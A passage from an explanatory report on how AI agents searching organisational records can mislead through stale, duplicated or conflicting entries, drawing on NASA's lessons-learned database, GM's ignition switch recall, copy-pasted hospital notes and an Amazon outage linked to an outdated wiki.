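NASA had meanwhile weakened its rules. In 2002 and 2005 it required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project. From 2007 it required lessons only at the end, when the people who made the early decisions might have left. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew of the requirement. One said that recording lessons was "essentially unfunded" work on projects already short of time and money, and that teams broke up soon after launch.

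The Chief Engineer, whose office ran the system, admitted that it did not work as designed and agreed to write a proper strategy. He still defended the $750,000 a year his office spent on the system. He argued that the benefits of sharing lessons were hard to quantify, but that the monthly usage figures showed the money was well spent and that the database was only one of several tools, though the auditors remained skeptical.

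He was right that the system did not have to help often. Preventing one loss like that of the Climate Orbiter would have saved $75 million, enough to cover a century of spending at that rate. But usage figures are poor evidence that the system ever prevented one. GAO had pointed out in 2002 that NASA counted searches and visits but not how often anyone applied a lesson. Agents would make such counts even less informative, since one question to an agent can set off dozens of searches.

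### The database since the audit

NASA still calls the system the "principal mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons, and says that a Chief Knowledge Officer and a network of knowledge staff now maintain it. Some managers asked in 2001 for automatic notice of new lessons in their field, and NASA has since begun sending it to registered users. NASA's description of the system covers the approval and indexing of new lessons but does not mention any later review of old ones.

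Language-model tools for the database itself seem to be mostly ideas and prototypes. In his slides, Bell suggests a search tool inside Excel, a chatbot that asks users what they need and recommends lessons, and automatic summaries. He offered these ideas for a discussion of their benefits, drawbacks and validation.

One of his examples shows why validation matters. In it, ChatGPT turned a dry entry about tracking software requirements on an instrument for the International Space Station into a story. The entry recommends handling these requirements within a project's normal process. The story includes that point, but it also places the engineers aboard the station, and its moral, to "embrace the established wisdom and tools at hand", is too vague to apply on its own.

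In *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026) describe a working prototype of a web tool that searches more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and lessons-learned reports before a language model answers. They tested it with automated measures and with users, and report that it was effective for both technical and non-technical people. This is decent evidence that such a tool can find and explain lessons, but these tests can't show whether a project would change its design as a result.

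An internal NASA agent called Holy Grail summarized information from ten data domains to help officials judge whether the crewed Moon mission Artemis II was ready to fly, according to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* (2026). The agent did not make the decision. The article does not list the domains, so it is unclear whether they include the lessons-learned database.

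### What an agent could fix

An agent could remove most of the search problem. It could go through 900 lessons in minutes, and similarity search would find a relevant one even if its author had filed it under the wrong heading. It could also compare a new design document with the database without being asked, which would help the managers who had never heard of the system. NASA had this aim in 2002, when a team drafted a plan to deliver lessons to people as they were making critical decisions, but the agency never finalized it.

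NASA staff added about 20 entries a year to the database, so most of what the agency's engineers learned was probably never there for an agent to find. If an agent reports no known problems with a type of valve, a supervisor should conclude only that nobody recorded one, not that the valve is safe.

Agents could also draft lessons from test reports and meeting notes for engineers to correct. This would save time, but it would not make people more candid. A manager who fears for her career can delete an embarrassing paragraph from the agent's draft as easily as she could leave it out of her own. If staff know that an agent is reading their notes for mistakes, they may also become more careful about what they write.

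### Why easier search can spread stale lessons

Old lessons in NASA's database did limited harm partly because few people read them. Suppose an entry from 1996 recommends keeping a spacecraft's batteries on a constant trickle charge before launch. That could suit the nickel-based batteries of the time, but it can damage the lithium-ion batteries common now. An engineer who found the entry would probably notice its age and ask a colleague. An agent might repeat the advice in a summary for every team that asked about charging, without the date or the type of battery.

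The outdated battery lesson is harder to catch than the kitchen chain's old refund rule. Head office had written a new memo on refunds, which a better search could have ranked first. The battery lesson went out of date because the technology changed, and that can happen without anyone writing a new document. The old entry may still be the best match in the database, and a preference for recent documents won't help if there is no newer one on the subject.

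A simple calculation shows when easier search is worth having. Let N be the number of lessons that people act on, s the share of these that are stale, b the benefit of acting on a good lesson, and c the cost of acting on a stale one:

net benefit = N × [(1 − s) × b − s × c]

The result is positive only if s is less than b/(b + c). If the harm from a stale lesson is four times the benefit of a good one (b = 1, c = 4), the limit is 20%. A stale share of 10% then gives an average gain of 0.5 per lesson, and a share of 30% gives an average loss of 0.5. Better search raises N, so it multiplies the gain or the loss. It may also raise s if people check a fluent summary less carefully than an old database entry. Nobody seems to have measured s for NASA's lessons, though researchers have measured how fast some software documentation goes out of date.

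A strong model would probably catch the battery error from general knowledge. It is less likely to know that NASA has rebuilt a test stand or changed an approval rule. *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report that proposes language-model search across NASA's archives, warns that historical data does not always reflect policy changes. It also says that managers must be able to trace summaries to their source. Tracing would reveal the date of the battery entry, but a supervisor would still need to know that the advice no longer applied.

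NASA had a better experience with a different collection, its standards, directives and procedures. The software company Element 84 built a tool called Atlas that answers questions from these documents. In *What is NASA Atlas?*, the company recalls that experts sometimes called an answer wrong, then found that the official guidance had changed since they learned it. Atlas was right in these cases because somebody had updated the documents. If nobody has reviewed a lesson, an expert may be the only one who knows it is out of date.

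One engineer could review the 900 old lessons in about 11 weeks, at half an hour each. An agent could first compare each lesson with current standards and mark those that mention retired parts or procedures, leaving engineers to decide the doubtful cases. It could also draft the links between lessons and engineering standards that six of NASA's ten centers lacked in 2012. Each lesson would then need a named owner and a date for its next review, and the agent should show both whenever it cites the lesson.

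## A changed part with an unchanged number: General Motors' ignition switch

Engineers at General Motors (GM) spent years trying to find out why airbags failed in some of the company's small cars. A colleague had approved a redesigned ignition switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, which misled the engineers into thinking that older and newer cars had the same switch.

### The defect and its victims

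The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee, a rough road or a heavy key ring could move the key out of "Run" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not deploy in a crash.

GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of 15 to 25 newton-centimeters. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch*, a set of slides for a recall decision in December 2013, shows why a weaker switch was dangerous. A fob and three keys together weighed about 0.2 pounds. On the worst pothole in GM's tests, the car jolted at 13 times the force of gravity, which briefly made the keys and fob pull like a weight of 2.66 pounds. That is enough to turn a switch with a torque of 10 newton-centimeters, which takes about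 2 pounds, but not one with a torque of 20, which takes about 4. This is a rough estimate because it treats a jolt as a steady weight.

GM originally said it knew of 13 deaths. By August 2015, a compensation fund that GM paid for had linked 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch (Korosec, 2015, *Ten times more deaths linked to faulty switch than GM first reported*). The fund rejected 91% of the 4,343 claims it received. But its lawyers did no technical evaluations, and Autoblog (2015) reported that 61% of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as alcohol or not wearing a seatbelt. The number of deaths the switch caused is therefore uncertain, though probably well above 13.

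### Who knew what

In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas told senators that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014). Much of what the public knows about events inside GM comes from his report.

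The switch was too weak from the start. In January 2002, every set of samples tested by Delphi, the supplier, fell below specification, according to *How one rogue employee can upend a whole company* (Taylor and Ziegler, 2014). Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved it anyway, and Valukas's investigators found nobody else at GM who knew it was below specification. Many people did know that the key slipped. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005, explaining the low torque and the risk of stalling.

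On April 26, 2006, DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch with a stronger spring and a longer plunger, the small pin that holds the key in position. He kept the part number, which violated GM's rules, according to Automotive News Europe (2014). The new version also had a new circuit board. GM Authority's *How Ignition Switch Engineer Ray DeGiorgio Deliberately Conned His Colleagues* reports that the work order listed the circuit board but not the spring and plunger. DeGiorgio and Delphi therefore held the record of the mechanical change, in the approval papers and in Delphi's files, but the engineers investigating crashes were the ones who would need it.

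A handful of engineers in other departments also received e-mails describing the changed part but apparently did not grasp what they meant, according to a footnote in the Valukas report described in a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2014). DeGiorgio has told investigators, including under oath, that he does not remember authorizing the change, but Valukas concluded that he knew what he was approving.

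By 2007 two outside investigations had worked out why the airbags failed. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, had examined a fatal Cobalt crash from 2006 and linked the airbag failure to the ignition switch. He shared his findings with an Indiana University team that was studying the crash for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The team searched NHTSA's own database and found at least six complaints of the switch cutting off the engine, according to Lincoln Daily News. The team reached the same conclusion as Young, and its report included a bulletin GM had sent to its dealers.

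GM's crash investigators needed this explanation most, and the company had an electronic copy of Young's report in its files. But none of the engineers who investigated the airbags reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

NHTSA also had the explanation and failed to use it. *New House Report Blasts NHTSA*, a Cars.com article about a congressional inquiry, says the agency failed to link three investigations of Cobalt crashes in which airbags had not deployed. According to *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*, in The Regulatory Review, GM filed a fatal Cobalt crash under a code that did not match the trooper's report, and NHTSA did not check such codes.

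In 2009 a GM safety engineer noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. He asked DeGiorgio, the person most likely to know, who told him there had been no change that would affect the problem. The engineer did not have the approval papers, which would have contradicted this answer, or any other record to check it against.

The answer came from a lawsuit. Brooke Melton died in her 2005 Cobalt in 2010, and her family's lawyer hired Mark Hood, a forensic engineer. Hood compared a 2005 switch with a replacement from a dealer and found the replacement harder to turn. He then took apart switches from wrecked cars, he recalls in *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers. Slides by his firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), show that the old plunger was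 10.6 millimeters long and the new one 12.2, and that the torque had risen from 9.24 newton-centimeters to 17.57.

The family's lawyer questioned DeGiorgio about the difference in April 2013. Delphi confirmed the change to GM on October 29, according to GM's slides. GM notified the regulator of the defect on February 7, 2014, and the first recall covered 619,122 cars, according to NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014). The recall eventually grew to about 2.6 million cars.

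### One number for two switches

Engineers use part numbers to determine whether two parts are interchangeable. Because GM's old and new switches had the same number, anyone who compared a 2005 car with a 2008 car in the parts records would see the same switch listed for both. The records had a single entry for the two switches, whereas the kitchen chain had two texts that could be compared.

The records of accidents and complaints did suggest that something had changed. GM's slides give the rate of reports that might involve a slipping key:

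| Model year | Reports per 100,000 vehicles per year |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 19.6 |
| 2006 | 7.4 |
| 2007 | 1.3 |

But these figures would not have led even an honest investigator straight to the redesign. The largest fall came between 2005 and 2006, before the new switch was in use, and GM's staff knew of no change that explained it. Four of the five airbag failures in 2007 models involved cars built after GM believed it had started fitting the new switch. In 8 of the 23 suspected crashes, the car's recorder showed the key still in "Run".

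The shared number also made the recall harder to plan. GM did not know exactly when the new switch had gone into production, or which version a dealer had fitted during a repair. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain* quotes a GM executive saying the Valukas report did not address other part-number changes. GM sources told WardsAuto that this uncertainty led the company to recall millions of other older vehicles.

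### Evidence in separate departments

Understanding the crashes required knowing three facts. Design engineers and dealers knew that the key slipped easily out of "Run". The car's electrical system was designed so that the airbags switched off when this happened. GM's lawyers knew from claims and lawsuits that people were dying in Cobalts whose airbags had not deployed. Valukas found that the engineers who investigated stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not understand its connection to the airbags. They treated the slipping key as a nuisance and debated whether a repair was worth the money.

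Taylor and Ziegler give DeGiorgio too much of the blame. They attribute a seven-year delay to the unchanged part number and blame one "rogue employee" in their headline. Young and the Indiana team explained the Wisconsin crash without knowing about the redesign and with far less information than GM had. Knowing about the redesign would have helped GM's engineers confirm the explanation and would probably have shortened their inquiry a good deal, as Valukas argues. But somebody at GM could have connected the slipping key to the airbags in 2007 by reading the trooper's report.

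### How far to trust the Valukas report

Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, was already GM's outside counsel, so he was investigating a client. In a letter to him, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It complained that Valukas had not examined the 2,039 death and injury reports that GM had filed with the regulator on the recalled cars. It also objected to his account of GM engineers who did not see stalling as a safety problem. In May 2004, one of GM's senior committees had approved a safety recall of other vehicles because they could stall.

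More omissions from the Valukas report came to light later. In November 2014, Insurance Journal (2014) reported on e-mails from the previous December in which a GM contract employee ordered at least 500,000 replacement switches. The e-mails were sent about six weeks before top executives say they learned how serious the problem was. Senator Dean Heller noted at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that Delphi had relevant documents it had not supplied to Valukas (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2015).

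The report is still reliable on the part change, because Hood's measurements and GM's own slides support it. It is less reliable on what managers knew and why they delayed, and prosecutors took a harsher view of that. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, GM staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. They hid this from the regulator for about 20 months and kept their inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect and paid $900 million. Poor records can therefore explain much of the delay before 2012 but much less of it afterwards, and an agent that found the answer in 2013 would have told some people what they already knew.

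### What an agent would find

Suppose that in 2010 GM had given an agent access to every file in the company and asked whether the Cobalt's ignition switch had changed since 2005. It would have met something like this:

| Source | Contents | Apparent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts records | Part number 10392423 for every year | No change |
| DeGiorgio's reply in 2009, if anyone wrote it down | No relevant change | No change |
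| Work order for the 2006 version | New circuit board | An electrical change only |
| Approval papers, April 2006 | New spring and plunger | The switch changed |
| Delphi's component records | A new plunger, number 741-79378 | The switch changed |
| Accident and complaint reports | Fewer problems in later cars | Something changed |

A search by part number would lead the agent to the wrong answer, and DeGiorgio's reply would seem to confirm it. But the unchanged number and the reply came from the same engineer, so the agent should count them as one piece of evidence. This is a good reason to record who made each entry as well as when.

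The agent would also have to look at the switch's individual components. Delphi gave the new plunger its own number, so comparing component lists from before and after April 2006 would show the change. But the agent would need to know that such lists existed, and searching for "airbag" would probably not find them, because someone writing about a spring has no reason to mention airbags. The agent would have to trace the connection from the airbag to its power supply, then to the ignition switch, and then to the plunger that holds the key in place.

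Next, it should compare measurements of the components. In May 2012, GM staff visited a salvage yard with 44 of the relevant cars and measured the torque of their switches. The slides report with 99% confidence that switches from before and after the change belonged to two different populations. They put the difference in average torque between 0.9 and 10.7 newton-centimeters. That range is wide, but supposedly identical parts should not differ. An agent that routinely checked measurements against part numbers could have flagged this and asked an engineer to investigate.

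GM may not have had all of these documents in 2010. According to its slides, it could not confirm the new spring and plunger until Delphi supplied details in October 2013. An agent that found neither the approval papers nor a component list would have only an unchanged part number and a puzzling fall in failures. It should then report that the records could not establish whether the switches were the same, ask Delphi for its files, and recommend taking apart one switch from 2005 and one from 2008, which is essentially what Hood did for a single lawsuit.

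Even a complete set of documents would leave some questions open. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* says production of the new switch started sometime after June 26, 2006, while GM's slides put the change in early November but call the date unconfirmed. One remedy on the slides was to replace the switches only in cars built before November. An agent that reported "November 2006" as an established date could have helped exclude cars with the weak switch from the recall. A dealer may also have fitted a different switch after a car was built, so only an inspection can establish which switch a particular car has.

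The agent's findings should also go to somebody other than the engineer who approved the part. In 2009 the safety engineer's suspicion went no further because DeGiorgio himself answered it. A safety manager outside the design team would be a better recipient, ideally with the approval papers attached. GM would still have to decide who may see the results, since combining these files could expose confidential legal advice.

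### How well models handle conflicting records

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on records that disagree in a similar way. It simulates 30 workplace projects, based on public papers and reports, in which colleagues share results, find mistakes and issue corrections, but the earlier records stay in place. The models must answer 1,613 questions about the resulting 7,140 items, which include chat messages, e-mails, meeting notes, slides and images.

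For each question, a search program selected 10 or 50 records and passed them to the model in date order. The questions included 212 about sources that contradict one another, 212 about earlier versions of a fact that had since changed, and 87 that had no answer in the records. The researchers created some of the unanswerable questions by changing a name or condition in an answerable one. A language model graded the responses.

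These are the percentages of correct answers from the four commercial models:

| Model | Conflicting sources, 10 records | Conflicting sources, 50 records | Unanswerable, 10 records | Unanswerable, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.3 | 55.2 | 65.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4 | 52.8 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.8 | 46.7 | 87.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.4 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 80.5 |

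In one of the failures, a corrected memo changed an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while an older page still had 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the corrected interview count, 34. An agent at GM could make the same kind of mistake by finding the new circuit board and reporting it as the only change to the switch.

The search caused much of the trouble. With 10 records, the search program found only 41% of the evidence the questions required, and with 50 it found 57%. So the models often answered without seeing the document that would have revealed the conflict, and their low scores are weaker evidence of how well they resolve a conflict once they have both sides. When Lee and colleagues supplied 100 records instead of 10, the overall score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 52.6% to 75.9%.

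More records did not always help a model recognize that it had no answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the unanswerable questions fell from 87.4% to 74.7% when it received 50 records instead of 10. There were only 87 such questions, so the drop amounts to 11 answers and may not mean much. But a model may find it harder to recognize that it has no answer when many of its records look relevant, and a car company's files would contain a great deal about ignition switches.

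The benchmark uses invented workplaces, and newer models would probably score higher. It also gives each model a single batch of records, whereas a working agent can search again if it notices a gap. An agent at GM could also have asked somebody to take a switch apart, which no question in the benchmark requires.

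## Copied text in hospital records

GM's parts records had one entry for two different switches. Hospital records often have the opposite problem. Clinicians copy an observation from one note to the next until it appears in dozens of them. A wrong or outdated statement can then look well confirmed to a doctor, or to an AI agent that searches the chart.

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His chart listed "PE" in his medical history, which doctors use to mean pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, so the emergency doctor ordered a scan. The patient said he had never had such a clot. The doctor traced the letters to a note from nearly ten years earlier, where they stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted them under the wrong heading, and people writing later notes copied them.

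The doctor added a correction, but Hirschtick feared that "the popular vote may carry the day", because many entries in the chart recorded an embolism and only one contradicted them.

### Why clinicians copy

American clinicians generally write a new note for every visit, or for every day of a hospital stay, and each clinician writes a separate one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) traces this practice to paper charts. As a result, no single page describes how a long illness developed. A doctor who wants the whole history in one place has to copy an earlier note and add to it.

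Some notes now contain little newly written text. Grattan, Florig and colleagues analyzed 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon for *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (2026). In the notes of residents, who are doctors in training, 50% of the text was copied and 34% came from templates, which can fill in items such as laboratory results automatically. The residents had typed or dictated only 16%.

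Copying saves time and keeps important facts in view. Steinkamp and colleagues found that notes on telephone calls contain little copied text but average only 42 new words each, so a reader has to open about a dozen of them to find 500 words of new information. A ban on copying could scatter information across the rest of the chart in the same way. Hirschtick accepts copying a patient's medical history if the doctor checks it with the patient and records the date of the check. But in interviews for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted forgetting to update text they had copied, especially in hectic settings.

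### How much of the record is copied

Steinkamp and colleagues examined every electronic note that staff at Penn Medicine, a large health system in Pennsylvania, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The 104 million notes covered nearly 2 million patients and contained 33 billion words. A program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked the run as a duplicate if it had already appeared in that patient's record.

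Duplicates made up 50.1% of the text. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from other people's notes. In the longest records, the duplicated share approached 60%. The method misses paraphrases, which makes the total too low, but it also counts template wording that nobody copied from another note.

The duplicated share of the text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artifact, because the collection starts in January 2015 and a passage copied from a 2014 note would have counted as new. But Grattan and colleagues, using the record system's log of what users had pasted, also found an increase, from 42% to 56% of residents' text between 2017 and 2022. The trend is probably real, though perhaps less steep than in the Penn figures.

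### Copied errors and harm to patients

A copied plan can look like a treatment the patient is receiving. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman with cancer whose admission note planned heparin injections to prevent blood clots. Nobody ordered them. A new team took over the next day and copied the plan, and the same note went into the chart on four consecutive days, signed by senior doctors. The woman went home without receiving any heparin and returned two days later with a pulmonary embolism. Heparin reduces the risk of clots but doesn't eliminate it, so nobody can be sure it would have prevented this one.

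Grattan and colleagues measured how common such errors are by comparing the copied text in 173 residents' notes with test results, orders and the medication administration record, which lists the drugs nurses actually gave. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. In one case, a copied passage reported that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and that doctors were stopping dobutamine, a heart drug. The measurement had since worsened, and the doctors had restarted the drug.

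The 86% figure probably overstates the damage copying does. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. A doctor typing from scratch could have made the same mistake. Outdated statements, of which there were 58, were the only kind of error more common in notes with more copied text, and that correlation was weak (0.22). One reviewer checked the notes, and the study did not measure harm.

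There is much less evidence of harm. Kearney-Strouse cites a 2013 study of 190 diagnostic errors in primary care. Copying occurred in 7.4% of the notes and contributed to the error in 35.7% of those cases, or about five errors (2.6% of the total). The Joint Commission's *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* also mentions several case reports of harm, including one about a man who died of a heart attack after his doctor failed to diagnose heart disease. PSNet, a federal patient-safety website, summarizes a systematic review that found copying common but the evidence of harm "limited". Serious harm from copying may well be rare, but it is also hard to detect, because somebody has to trace the wrong statement back through years of notes, as the emergency doctor did.

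### One medication list in four notes

Suppose that a hospital patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and a doctor lists it in a note on March 2. On March 4 the patient has a stomach bleed and another doctor stops the drug. The residents keep copying the old list. On March 6 a doctor asks an AI agent whether the patient is taking a blood thinner, and the agent's search returns the five passages most similar to the question:

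| Rank | Date of note | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 6 | Medication list with apixaban | 0.84 |
| 2 | March 5 | The same list | 0.84 |
| 3 | March 3 | The same list | 0.84 |
| 4 | March 2 | The same list | 0.84 |
| 5 | March 4 | "Stomach bleed overnight. Apixaban stopped." | 0.79 |

Four passages support the wrong answer and one supports the right one, but one doctor wrote the list and the other three passages are copies of it. The copies add no evidence. If doctors are right nine times out of ten, the odds that the patient was still taking the drug are therefore 1 to 1 before anyone considers the dates. If four doctors had each checked the drug independently and a fifth had disagreed, the odds would have been 9⁴ to 9, or 729 to 1. The same reasoning applies to the two GM records that came from one engineer.

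If a resident copies the list again on March 7, six passages will match the question, and the correction will rank sixth. A search that returns five passages will then leave out the correction, and the agent will have no sign that anything is wrong.

Preferring recent passages would have helped with the kitchen chain's refund rule, but it would do harm in this chart because the copies from March 5 and 6 are dated later than the correction. The agent needs the date when somebody first wrote the list or last checked it, but most searches have only the date of the note.

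Experiments outside medicine suggest that repetition sways language models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places. Most of the models preferred a fact from a government agency to one from a social media user. When the user's statement appeared twice, all 13 preferred the user's version. When it appeared once, with two users named as its sources, they stayed with the agency's version. The repeated text therefore mattered more than the number of people behind it. Instructions to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect.

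*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found something similar with contested public questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Four models read documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents.

These models are older or smaller than today's best, and Schuster and colleagues did not let theirs reason before answering. A stronger model might detect that four passages are identical. Repetition can also be harmless. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) points out that duplicates crowd out other relevant material only if there is some to find, and that they may reinforce a correct answer. Most copied statements in a chart are presumably correct, so repetition is dangerous mainly when somebody has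 written a correction.

### How well models read patient records

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built by Stanford researchers from 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The reference answers came from the earlier notes of 68 patients with long records. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts in those answers. The models invented very little, and 99.2% of the facts in a sample of their answers matched the record.

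Duplicated text contributed to some of the omissions. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked about the latest bone marrow biopsy of a patient with a blood disease. When it received the most recent notes in bulk, it contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed. The report was in its context, but repeated text and unclear dates made it hard to identify. The model found the report when a similarity search selected the passages instead. Across the models, similarity search matched or beat the bulk method while using 69% less text.

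A statement can match the record and still be false. For example, a model that reported the 78-year-old man's pulmonary embolism would have counted as accurate on this measure.

Other studies compared AI summaries with doctors' own. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised AI and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were written by AI. They found the AI summaries about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and in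 85.3% when AI had.

Doctors who used a summary tool built into their record system also gave mostly positive feedback in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. They reported missing information more often than invented information, though one summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". GPT-4, an older model, did worse at summarizing 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) reports that 42% of those summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low.

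None of these studies counted how often a model repeated a copied error, and no published study seems to have done so with real charts. The nearest evidence comes from *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, which found that a model sometimes got timing wrong, presenting a long-standing condition as a new complaint or assigning an old test result to the current visit. Giving the model sample summaries greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by taking outdated statements like the 58 in the Oregon notes, asking models about the same facts, and comparing the answers with the administration record.

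### Removing duplicates and showing dates

Removing copied text from charts leaves models much less to process but has not made them noticeably more accurate. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called TRACE, which deleted template text and kept only the first copy of each duplicated passage. TRACE identified copied text partly from the record system's log of which notes had been copied from. It cut the charts of 1,000 patients by 47%. A model then extracted facts about liver transplants and births from full and shortened charts. With the shortened charts, its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.004 for transplants and fell by 0.009 for births. Most of these facts were stable, such as a patient's other illnesses, so the test provides little evidence about drugs that doctors start and stop.

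Keeping the first copy would work well for the apixaban patient, because the agent would read the March 2 list before the March 4 correction. But if a doctor restarted apixaban on March 10 and reused the old wording, the program would delete the new entry, and the agent would conclude that the patient was no longer taking the drug.

Looser matching also risks treating an order and its reversal as duplicates. *CARE* (2026), a study of safety checks for medical summaries, counted two sentences as near-duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their distinct words. "Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation" and the same sentence with "Stop" in place of "Continue" would meet that threshold, because they share eight of ten distinct words. *CARE* used the rule only to measure repetition, but *CLI-RAG* (2025) describes a system that filters out highly similar passages before a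 model reads them. Such a filter could drop the order to stop the drug if its threshold were too loose.

Grouping the copies would be safer than deleting them. The agent could show the medication list once, with the date it was first written, the number of later copies and any passage that contradicts it. The emergency summary study recommends putting explicit dates in the prompt and linking statements to their source notes, but there is little direct evidence on how much dates help by themselves.

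An agent with access to the administration record can also check whether nurses are giving the drugs listed in a note. Staff discovered the missing heparin this way, after the woman had returned with a clot. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models cannot tell whether a carried-forward medication list is accurate, particularly when they lack clinical context. That is true of a model that sees only the note. Grattan and colleagues reviewed 180 notes because that was the most one person could manage, but an agent could compare every new note with the administration record on the day a doctor writes it. It should send any mismatch to the doctor in charge, since either the note or the order could be wrong.

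### When AI-written notes return to the chart

Hospitals now use AI to write notes as well as read them. If a doctor files an AI summary that includes the old medication list, the list gets a new date and new wording. A search for ten identical words may miss the duplication, and the next model may treat the summary as a separate source. The summary may also leave out details. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) warns that small inaccuracies can accumulate or persist when summaries feed into later documentation.

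Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with records of 300 hospital stays from before language models. They inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes into the records and had seven open-weight models write an account of each stay. In the most extreme condition, the summaries made up half the record. The main model's accounts then scored about half a point lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than they did with the same amount of copied human text.

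This effect was modest, about half as large as the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The copied human text made little difference. That is mildly reassuring about everyday copying, although Liu and colleagues had not chosen passages that were wrong. The decline came from what the summaries contained rather than from AI wording, since the accounts were no worse when a model rephrased copied notes without changing their content.

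In a second experiment, they added a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as a possibility. It reappeared in 24.6% of the main model's accounts when it was related to the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The models almost never turned the possibility into a confirmed diagnosis. But a clinician who reviewed seven cases in which a model had repeated a truly unsupported diagnosis judged that five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The usual quality scores for summaries did not reveal the problem.

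Liu and colleagues tested only one round of this. If five later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating the diagnosis, the chance that at least one repeated it would be about 76% (1 − 0.754⁵). The true figure could be lower, because some diagnoses are easier to dismiss than others, or higher, because each repetition adds another copy for the next model to read.

A hospital could reduce this risk by labeling AI summaries, linking each statement to the original note, and leaving the summaries out of the collection that its agents search. Labeling becomes harder once a doctor has edited a summary, because it then mixes the doctor's own observations, which an agent needs to see, with the model's restatement of a list that nobody has checked since March 2.

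## Outdated internal pages: the Amazon retail incident of March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon disclosed that one of several recent outages on its shopping site had involved an engineer following bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A single old page may have been enough to produce the bad advice, whereas in hospital charts an old statement can look well confirmed because it has been repeated.

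### What Amazon has disclosed

Amazon's retail technology staff review the site's performance at a weekly meeting. On March 10 they discussed a few outages that had occurred over a week. Amazon said on its website that the outages were unrelated to one another and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said it had addressed the issue and updated its guidance to staff.

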